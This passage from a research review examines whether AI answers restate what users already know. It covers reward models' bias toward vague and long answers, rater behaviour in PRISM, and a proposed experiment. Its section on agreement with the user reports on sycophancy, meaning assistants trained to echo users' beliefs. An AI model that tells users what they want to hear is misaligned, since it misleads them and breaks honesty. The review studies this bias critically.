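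The teaching strategies may also have weakened the link between ratings and learning. The Socratic assistant was told to write no more than three short sentences and to withhold the full answer even when the user asked for it. That could annoy people while making them work more out for themselves. The published correlations don't separate the strategies, so this is only a possibility.

KnowChat therefore gives good reason not to use quality ratings in place of a test. It is weaker evidence about whether raters dislike new information, because a test score measures what people learned, and a reply can contain a lot of new information that nobody learns.

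An AI judge's quality ratings also did not reliably predict how much simulated users learned. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave GPT-5.4 the second-lowest rating for conversations with novices, although GPT-5.4 produced the third-highest gain for them. Across the nine assistants, the rank correlation between gain and rated quality was only 0.17 for novices. It was about 0.9 for advanced users, but their gains differed so little between assistants that the correlation could easily change with more conversations.

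### Estimating what a real user knows

In KnowSim, the researchers decided what each simulated user knows. An assistant has to work this out for a real person, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge remains difficult in open conversation. Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem because an assistant needs to know someone's level of knowledge to choose suitable questions, but often has to ask suitable questions to find out that level. In their example about buying a camera, a novice describes what the camera is for and an expert lists technical requirements.

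*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimated people's expertise from what they typed and how they typed it. Forty students sent 1,270 queries about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The system gave a language model the text of the query along with the typing speed, pauses and corrections for each word. People who reported more expertise typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

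| Method | Average error on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Text and typing | 0.40 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Best earlier method tested | 1.16 |
| Random guessing | 1.60 |

An average error of 0.40 is small, but the comparison with earlier methods makes it look more impressive than it is. More than half of the queries (651) were labeled "novice", and guessing "novice" every time would give an average error of 0.95, which is lower than the best earlier method's.

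ExPerT also had ten other queries from the same person, each with that person's own rating. The model was instructed to estimate the user's usual level from these examples and normally adjust it by no more than one point. Much of its accuracy may therefore come from users' earlier ratings of themselves. It did worse when the examples came from other people, as they would for a new user. It was least accurate for experts, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for novices.

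Adapting answers to the estimated level did raise satisfaction. In a follow-up with 16 of the students, average satisfaction was 3.59 out of 5 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers adapted to the estimated level and 4.01 for answers adapted to the level they reported. Higher satisfaction doesn't mean that the adapted answers taught them more, as the KnowChat ratings show.

More text from a person doesn't necessarily help a model estimate what that person knows. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, asked seven models to estimate employees' knowledge from their workplace chat messages on Slack. The best model's estimates differed from 27 employees' self-ratings by 21 percentage points on average, and its accuracy depended only weakly on how many messages a person had written.

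Other researchers adapt methods from educational testing. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Ask Good Questions for Large Language Models*, use item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers. With a single concept, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aθ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the person's knowledge, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people who know the concept from those who don't. If *a* and *b* are both 1, someone with a *θ* of 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone with a *θ* of 2 has a 73% chance.

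Chat users seldom answer test questions, so Wu and Lu's system records a correct answer on the user's behalf whenever a reply covers a concept, and raises *θ*. It therefore assumes that people learn whatever the assistant tells them. Over 20 rounds, estimated knowledge of one concept in oil recovery rose from 1.44 to 4.85, but Wu and Lu do not report how far their estimates were from what real users knew. They report that accuracy reached 100%, but a language model answered the questions with access to the conversation, so this result shows only that the conversation contained the answers.

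Tutoring provides better evidence because students do answer questions. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, estimate a student's knowledge of each skill from the dialogue so far and predict whether the next answer will be right. According to *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), the method has an AUC of 0.76 on a set of mathematics dialogues. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, it gives the correct one the higher probability 76% of the time.

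An assistant can also ask the user directly. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) found that models' estimates of a user's expertise on a query often changed from one run to the next. It also notes that anyone can paste in a question full of jargon they don't understand, and proposes that the assistant check what the user knows before answering. Asking the bad sleeper what they had already tried would probably show whether they had heard the advice about coffee, which even a perfect estimate of their general expertise would not show.

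## Vague and specific answers compared by people and by preference models

An assistant could predict exactly what a user already knows and still repeat it, if its training rewarded familiar advice. If the preference model used in training scores vague answers highly, training will favour broad statements that most readers have heard before.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares preference models' choices with people's on five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, which means making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In one example, the vague answer to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat (the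 fat around the internal organs), which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Most adults could have written the vague answer themselves, but many would learn something from the specific one.

### Rewriting an answer twice

To test whether a preference model rewards vagueness, researchers need pairs of answers that differ only in how vague they are. Vague and specific answers from ordinary chats also differ in length, tone and accuracy. Researchers can remove many of these differences by asking a language model to rewrite one answer in a vaguer form, but the model may make other changes too.

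Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The table shows how a reward model scored one review.

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
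| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel costs a review 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero, because neither has any typos. Reber and colleagues therefore leave the original out of the calculation:

effect of a feature = average of [ score(rewrite with the feature) − score(rewrite without it) ]

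One version is a rewrite of the original, and the other is a rewrite of that rewrite. The unintended changes cancel out on average if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this method to vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote its answer as a broad overview that touched on many aspects without explaining any properly. It then rewrote the overview to explain only the most relevant aspect, in depth and at about the same length. The researchers compared the overview with this second rewrite.

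The two instructions change the answer's breadth as well as its specificity. The vague version covers many aspects of the question and the specific version mainly covers one, so someone who picks the vague version may simply want wider coverage. GPT-4o also had to add details that the overview lacked, and some may have been wrong. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for the quality of such rewrites, so researchers have to read them and judge.

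### Choices on 100 vagueness pairs

Each feature had 100 questions, with one pair of answers per question. For vagueness, people had written 78 of the questions about research on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers generated the other 22 on similar subjects. They chose scientific questions because these call for precise answers. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

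Four of the seven preference models were reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a preference dataset called Skywork. The other three were general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as automated judges. A reward model scores each answer separately, so Bharadwaj and colleagues counted the higher-scoring answer as its choice, however small the difference.

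The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is weak evidence that the models prefer vague answers to specific ones. It is much clearer that they differ from people. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, so they predicted people's choices no better than chance.

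People probably chose the vague answer in only 10% to 25% of pairs. This is a rough estimate from the paper's other figures, because the paper shows the rate itself only as a bar in a chart. Across the five features, the reward models' rates differed from people's by 20.5 points on average, or 102.5 points in total. Length accounted for 26.4 of those points, jargon for 26.6, and lists for almost none, which leaves about 49 for vagueness and agreement with the user. The models and people differed little on agreement, so most of the 49 points belong to vagueness.

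Suppose people chose the vague answer in 20 of 100 pairs and a model disagreed with them on 51. The model would then have chosen the vague answer in 46 of those 51 pairs and the specific answer in only five.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. Across the five features, it averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The automated judges also differed from people, most on length and vagueness.

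Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They often agreed, and the reported agreement rate implies that they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs that had a clear majority. But they regarded a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a flaw, and they knew how GPT-4o had produced the pairs, so they could probably recognise the vague version. As experts, they would also have learned little from a general overview of their field, which a newcomer might have found more useful than a detailed account of one method.

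### Longer answers

For length, GPT-4o made each answer longer and then shortened the longer version. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people, this time recruited online, chose it in 33.7%. Most of this gap comes from people's dislike of the longer answers, since their rate was about 16 points below an even split and the models' rate was about 10 points above it.

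That fits the results of Reber and colleagues, who measured how several reward models respond to length. Comparing the scores of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect than comparing double rewrites did. They conclude that much of the apparent bias towards length may come from how researchers measured it, because longer answers in ordinary data also tend to differ in other ways.

Lengthening an answer can add information, as the paper's example shows, even though GPT-4o had instructions to change only the length. The short version states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions a fall in cortisol, a stress hormone. A reader who didn't know these details would have good reason to prefer it. A cleaner test of padding would add only sentences that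 repeat what is already in the answer.

People also agreed with each other much less about length than the researchers did about vagueness. Counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, people's agreement about length averaged 71.9%, below the 75% expected from three people tossing coins. The majority verdict on any single length pair is therefore unreliable, and people's overall rate of 33.7% is better evidence than the model's disagreements with them on particular pairs.

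### Training data and added counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to look for the source of the models' preferences. Annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model could learn from such imbalances to treat lists and jargon as signs of a good answer.

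This explanation fits vagueness less well. Vagueness correlated with annotators' choices in the training data about as much as with people's choices in the experiment, where people mostly picked the specific answer. Annotators therefore probably did not favour vague answers. The researchers suggest that vague claims may avoid being marked down because they are harder to prove false, but did not test this.

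They then retrained the reward models with added counterexamples. For vagueness, they took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the model to prefer the original chosen answer to the vague rewrite. They did the same for the other features and mixed in ordinary conversations from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena).

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

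| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

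The models improved the most on vagueness. They also chose the longer answer less often, but it is unclear whether they agreed with people more on length. When the researchers combined the counterexamples for vagueness, jargon and length, the models chose the vague answer 38.5% of the time, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

The improvement may be smaller on vague answers from other sources. GPT-4o wrote both the counterexamples and the test answers from the same kind of instruction, so the preference models may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vagueness. The vague answer is also labelled as worse in every counterexample, even if the person asking needed an overview.

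Training a reward model to correct one bias can create another. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built training data to counter six biases in automated judges. When Reber and colleagues tested a reward model from that project with double rewrites, its improvement on length bias was smaller than it had first appeared, and the model may have begun to penalise complex answers. Such a penalty could count against novel answers, because explaining something unfamiliar often takes a more complex answer than repeating something familiar.

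None of these experiments trained an assistant with the reward models. The results give reason to expect that such training would make answers vaguer, but they do not show how large the effect would be or whether other parts of training would counteract it.

### Newer reward models

The vagueness experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have repeated it directly on newer ones. The closest follow-up, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether specific details that make a worse answer look better mislead LLM judges. In its example, the wrong answer is that 0.110 is greater than 0.90 by 0.20, and the extra figures make it look careful.

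Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed specific details from the better answer and added some to the worse one. The researchers kept a pair only if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the better answer. They made a similar set for length. The table shows how many of each judge's correct choices became wrong after the changes.

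| Judge | Length | Specific details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 45.5% |
| Skywork reward model, version 0.2 (8B) | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Skywork reward model, V2 (8B) | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 1.7% |

Version 0.2, one of the four reward models from the vagueness experiment, made more mistakes of both kinds than its successor, V2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more and better-filtered preference data. But a reward model could become less susceptible to misleading details by giving less credit for details in general, which would favor vague answers. We therefore can't tell from this improvement whether V2 chooses vague answers less often.

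### Vague and already known

Vagueness is a reasonable first clue that an answer restates what the reader already knows. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes, and 0.3 to the claim that it does so by reducing visceral fat. The specific claim can be true only if the broad one is, so it can't be more probable than the broad one. If both are true, becoming certain of the broad claim gives the reader an accuracy gain of 0.32 bits, and becoming certain of the specific claim gives a gain of 1.74 bits.

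This reasoning works only when the specific claim implies the broad one. In the experiment, the vague answers covered more topics than the specific ones. If a reader gives a probability of 0.8 to each of six unrelated broad claims, learning that all six are true gives the reader 1.93 bits, more than the single specific claim does. A reader can therefore learn more from an overview than from a detailed answer if they were unsure of many of the overview's points.

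A user may already know a specific fact or learn something new from a broad claim. The table gives examples of both for the bad sleeper, who has heard the usual advice.

| | Already known | New |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Good habits help people sleep. | Spending less time in bed can improve sleep. |
| Specific | Doctors advise adults to sleep at least seven hours a night. | About a quarter of the caffeine in a cup of coffee is still in the body ten hours later. |

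Vague answers are different from cautious ones. The vague exercise answer makes all of its claims with complete confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models scored direct but wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Learning that the evidence is uncertain may be the most useful part of an answer for a reader who was too sure of something.

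"Familiar knowledge bias", which Park and colleagues identified, sounds closer to a preference for restatement. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines it as a preference for answers that describe commonly encountered knowledge. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a question about someone who was too shy and "just kept the ice there". The correct answer is that the person did not try to ease the awkwardness. The wrong answer describes someone breaking the ice, the familiar expression. A judge that picks the wrong answer has misread the sentence, so Zhou and colleagues classify this as an error of understanding, not a bias. The example can't show whether a judge would prefer a familiar correct answer to an unfamiliar one.

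Nobody in the vagueness experiment recorded what the three researchers already knew, or asked them which answer told them more. To separate vagueness from familiarity, researchers could quiz readers and then have each choose between two answers of similar length and detail, one containing true claims the reader already knew and the other containing true claims the reader had missed in the quiz. Comparing readers' choices with a preference model's would show which favoured the familiar answer more. The model would also need a description of what each reader knew, because its input would otherwise be only the question and the answers.

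## What people reward when they rate AI answers

The preference models in the vagueness experiment chose vague answers far more often than people did. But people may also be biased, toward answers that repeat what they already know. If so, even a preference model that matched their choices perfectly would train assistants to tell users what they already know.

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains ratings of AI answers by people who had also said what they wanted from an AI. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 people to answers from 21 AI models.

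### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much various attributes of an AI's answers mattered to them. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

Ratings from different conversations are hard to compare. Suppose a generous rater asks complicated questions, gets long answers and scores them around 85, while a strict rater asks simple questions, gets short answers and scores them around 40. Pooling their ratings would make length look valuable even if neither of them cared about it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore compared each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

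rating = level of the conversation + Σ (weight × feature) + effect of the AI model + effect of screen position + error

The conversation's level accounts for everything its answers have in common, including the rater's generosity and the difficulty of the question. The researchers computed 12 features from each answer's text. Seven were meant to capture attributes from the survey, and five covered things not in the survey. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

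| Feature | Attribute in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Well-written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safe | +0.05 |

Participants had given "factual and informative" answers an average importance of 88.7, but length, which the survey never asked about, had the strongest link with ratings. The AI model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five features the survey hadn't asked about instead raised it to 23.1%. Those five features were therefore at least as closely tied to ratings as the seven measures, though the difference was small. Adding all 12 raised the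 figure to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

These results don't show that people who ask for facts want length. The text measure for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of wrong dates would score well. The score was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer, while longer answers did seem more factual to them. Participants who gave an attribute high priority also tended to favour AI models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their actual preferences, even though the text measures mostly failed to show this.

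A longer answer may contain more new information or more restatement. PRISM can't be used to separate the two, because it has no question about whether an answer was new to the rater. Someone who has slept badly for a year could truthfully call advice about coffee "factual and informative" even if they had already heard it many times.

Raters may have wanted more information. Half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and a length limit cut off 12.9% of answers mid-sentence. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. These percentages are rough because the program that searched the comments missed roughly four in five such requests.

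People mostly rejected the longer answers in the earlier experiment on length, but that experiment used GPT-4o to lengthen them deliberately, whereas a longer answer in PRISM may have covered more of the question. PRISM's answers also came from 2023 models under a length limit. An extra 50 words probably raise an answer's rating less when it is already several hundred words long.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether information about individual participants helped predict which answers they would prefer. A general model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information added only 0.13 percentage points. But none of that information covered what the person already knew about the question.

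### Familiar stories are easier to follow

People sometimes enjoy hearing what they already know. Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson (2017), in *The Novelty Penalty*, found this in four studies of storytelling.

According to Live Science's *Ya Had to Be There*, one study put 90 people into groups of three. One member of each group watched a video, either a talk on how clever crows are or an interview with a soda seller, and described it to the other two. Speakers expected listeners to enjoy the description more if they had not seen the video, but listeners who had seen it enjoyed the description more. In a second study, with 150 new participants, listeners also wrongly predicted that they would prefer hearing about a video they had not seen.

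The third study tested whether speakers tell a story better when they think their audience knows it. The researchers recorded 43 people telling stories and told some of them that their audience would know the video. Another 316 people watched one of the two videos and then a recording of someone describing the crow talk. Those who had seen the crow talk enjoyed the description more, regardless of what the storyteller had believed about the audience. In the fourth study, listeners also found familiar stories clearer. Cooney, Gilbert and Wilson conclude that speech is full of gaps, which listeners can fill if they know the story.

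Lead author Gus Cooney told the Harvard Gazette, in *'Make it new' isn't for everyone* (2017), that speakers should worry more about confusing their listeners than about delighting them. The same may apply to AI answers. "Grapefruit juice inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4" is new to most people, but few could use it without further explanation. Still, a written answer usually has fewer gaps than a story told from memory, and its reader can reread it or ask a question. The reader also asked for the information, whereas the listeners in these studies had not asked about the speakers' topics.

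Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an assistant fills gaps in a user's knowledge, in *I don't know anything about laptops!*. They asked 251 people to rate their own knowledge of laptops, then gave each person one of four versions of a shopping assistant. One version only recommended "8–16 GB" of RAM, while others also explained that RAM helps a laptop handle several tasks at once. Novices found the versions with explanations more helpful and felt they had learned more from them.

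Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions, although many experts must have already known some of what the explanations contained. The ratings therefore give no sign that experts reward restatement or object to it. But with four versions and two levels of knowledge, each group averaged only about 31 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

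### Trusting a source that agrees with you

A reader can also have a rational reason to favour restatement. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that readers who don't know how good a news source is will rate it more highly when its reports match what they already believe, because a good source is more likely to report what is probably true.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. The reader also thinks an assistant is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or unreliable (right 50% of the time). A reliable assistant would affirm the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and an unreliable one with probability 0.50. If the assistant affirms the claim, the probability that it is reliable rises from 0.50 to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50) = 0.60. The table compares this with a denial.

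| | Assistant affirms the claim | Assistant denies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the assistant is reliable | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.34 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.63 |
| Bayesian surprise about the claim | 0.06 bits | 0.11 bits |

The denial produces almost twice as much surprise but lowers the reader's trust. If the reader's rating reflects that trust, the answer that changed their beliefs less will get the higher score, even though the reader has made no mistake in reasoning.

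Restating what the reader already knows raises trust even more. If the reader is certain of a claim, a reliable assistant is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to affirm it as an unreliable one. If errors are independent, five such affirmations move the odds that the assistant is reliable from even to 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1. The reader is now 95% sure that the assistant is reliable but has learned nothing else. Five claims the reader had no idea about would have left that confidence at 50%.

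This result depends on unreliable assistants making as many mistakes about familiar facts as about obscure ones. In practice, even a poor assistant will correctly say that coffee keeps people awake. A reader who takes this into account should trust an assistant little more for saying so, but nobody seems to have measured whether raters do.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off. The bias is weaker when customers get independent evidence of what is true. People who rate an AI answer as soon as they have read it often have no such evidence, so training on their ratings could give assistants a strong incentive to slant their answers in the same way.

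### Agreement with the user's view

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) separates two possible reasons. Raters may like an answer that supports the user, whether or not they share the user's view, or they may like an answer that matches their own belief. Only the second is a preference for being told what they already believe, and it should affect ratings most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

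Later work suggests the preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how much answers in three human preference datasets agreed with claims in the user's message. The table compares the preferred answers with the alternatives.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
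| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Raters were right to favour answers that accepted a user's valid factual claim, and the gap for these claims was about 14 points in the first two datasets. But Chatbot Arena also had a gap of 23.4 points for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the answer that agreed less with such claims. The datasets used different raters and instructions, so a single figure for people's bias towards agreement would be misleading.

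These studies cover familiar content only when it repeats a view the user has expressed. The bad sleeper's question contains no claim to agree with, so the usual advice would count as neutral even though all of it is familiar. An answer can also agree with the user and give them a new reason for their view.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant needs some information about users to avoid telling them what they already know, but that information may also make it more likely to repeat their beliefs back to them.

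### Claims that raters cannot check

Raters can check familiar claims from memory. Unfamiliar claims take more work to check, and a cautious rater might mark them down because they could be false.

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, asked online workers to rate answers containing deliberate mistakes. For a question about combining mountain hikes with Malbec wine, the correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended Penedès in Spain, which does not produce Malbec. The mistakes did not significantly change workers' satisfaction (*p* = .306) and had little or no effect on how correct the answers seemed to them. A missing or invalid source did not make workers less confident either.

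So raters do find unfamiliar claims hard to check, but these workers did not mark them down and seem to have given the answers the benefit of the doubt. This weakens the case that caution makes raters favour familiar content, at least among paid workers with nothing at stake. A patient asking about a medicine might be more careful.

### Curiosity and new facts

Other research suggests that people value new information. Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021) argue in *What's new?* that readers are biased towards informative messages, because people use language largely to tell each other things the listener could not have predicted. *Commitment issues*, from the Psychonomic Society, describes research by Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman in which children and adults chose between familiar and novel objects. They wanted to learn about the novel ones but did not want to be stuck with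 them.

People may want to learn something new but not rate it highly afterwards. The listeners in the storytelling studies also expected to prefer the new story. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) likewise found that people underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience, such as visiting the same museum exhibit. Evidence about curiosity is therefore more relevant here if people rated the information after receiving it.

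*The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023) found that adding fun facts related to the task raised Alexa users' ratings by 9.7% in a test of more than 1,000 conversations. The facts were presumably new to many users, but they may also have raised ratings by making the conversations more entertaining.

*Information Seeking in the Spirit of Learning* (Rodriguez, Moon and colleagues, 2020) paired online workers for 14,048 conversations about places, with one playing a curious user and the other an assistant with facts from Wikipedia. Before the conversation, the user saw a list of 15 related people, places or things and marked the ones they knew. For Puerto Rico, the list included the United States and the Taíno, an indigenous people. During the conversation, users could "like" messages they found interesting, informative and relevant.

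Users mostly preferred facts that mentioned something they had marked as known. But someone who knows about the United States may not know a particular fact about its relationship with Puerto Rico, so many of these facts were probably new. This fits the storytelling studies and suggests that raters may reward an answer for restating what they already know when that introduces something new.

### Ratings that change when people repeat them

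Some ratings may not express a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one as they answered. They looked for the same problem in PRISM and found a participant who had sent "Hello" three times, received the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

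Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The exchange was identical in 44 of these inconsistent pairs, and the researchers judged that 25 of the 44 gave the rater no basis for a real preference. Because all 44 were selected for inconsistent scores, that proportion can't be applied to ratings in general.

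PRISM participants saw several answers side by side, which may explain part of the inconsistency. The same plain greeting might score 100 next to three poor replies and 10 next to three better ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The PRISM ratings were consistent enough for a general model to predict almost two-thirds of choices.

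*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed ten people the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, so a change in preference could not be due to a change in the alternatives. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a single choice between two acceptable answers is weak evidence of what someone wants.

Random changes of mind would make a preference for restatement harder to detect, but they would not create one. A consistent bias is more worrying because collecting more ratings would not average it away. For example, familiar content could gain an advantage if raters with no settled opinion favour whatever is easiest to read.

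### Testing whether raters prefer what they know

No published study appears to have measured which claims in an answer each rater already knew and related this to the rater's score. Several come close. Schott and colleagues asked about general knowledge of laptops, not about the particular facts in the advice. KnowChat compared ratings with what people learned, not with which claims they already knew.

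Łajewska and colleagues asked workers how familiar they were with each topic, but only after they had read the answer, when hindsight bias could already have made the topic seem more familiar. Familiarity was related to satisfaction in one of their two studies but not the other. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 200 people rated research ideas and said whether they had seen each one before. Adding a question about prior exposure to a rating task is therefore practical, though people's memory of having seen an idea is less reliable than a quiz.

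To test whether knowing a topic changes how people rate AI answers, experts and beginners would have to rate answers to the same prompts. *Prompt Your Mind* (2023) reports that people who knew a topic wrote more detailed prompts, got better answers and were more satisfied. Their higher ratings could have come entirely from the better answers.

Researchers could also randomly assign participants to learn different claims before they rate answers. They would write two answers to one question, equally long and specific, with different true claims in each. A week before the rating, half of the participants would study the claims in the first answer and the other half would study the claims in the second. A quiz would confirm what they had learned. The researchers would drop any claim that most people knew from the start. The table shows invented average ratings.

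| Participants | First answer | Second answer | Familiar minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the first answer's claims | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| Studied the second answer's claims | 62 | 72 | +10 |

The second answer is slightly better in itself, which lowers the first group's difference and raises the second group's by the same amount. Averaging the two differences cancels this effect and gives a preference of 8 points for familiar content. Asking participants afterwards which answer had told them more would show whether they had noticed the difference. Having them rate some pairs again a few days later would show how stable their choices were.

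Changing the answers would help to identify the reason for any preference:

| Possible reason | Change to the experiment | Expected effect on the preference for familiar content |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can't fill the gaps in new material | Add background to both answers | Smaller |
| Readers doubt claims they can't check | Tell participants that experts have checked both answers | Smaller |
| Readers dislike being contradicted | Use new claims that conflict with participants' beliefs | Larger |

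The experiment would need about 1,100 comparisons to detect a preference of 3 points, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. Participants in PRISM typically spread their scores for three or four answers over 52 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 points for one answer and 36 for the difference between two, and (2.8 × 36/3)² ≈ 1,100. Ten comparisons from each of 110 people would reach that total, but the experiment would need somewhat more because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

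Facts that people studied a week ago may feel different from facts they have known for years. Researchers could repeat the test with knowledge participants already had, using a quiz to find pairs of people who each know what the other does not. Those people would also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about sleep. But if both versions of the experiment gave similar results, neither recent learning nor personal interest would be likely to explain them.
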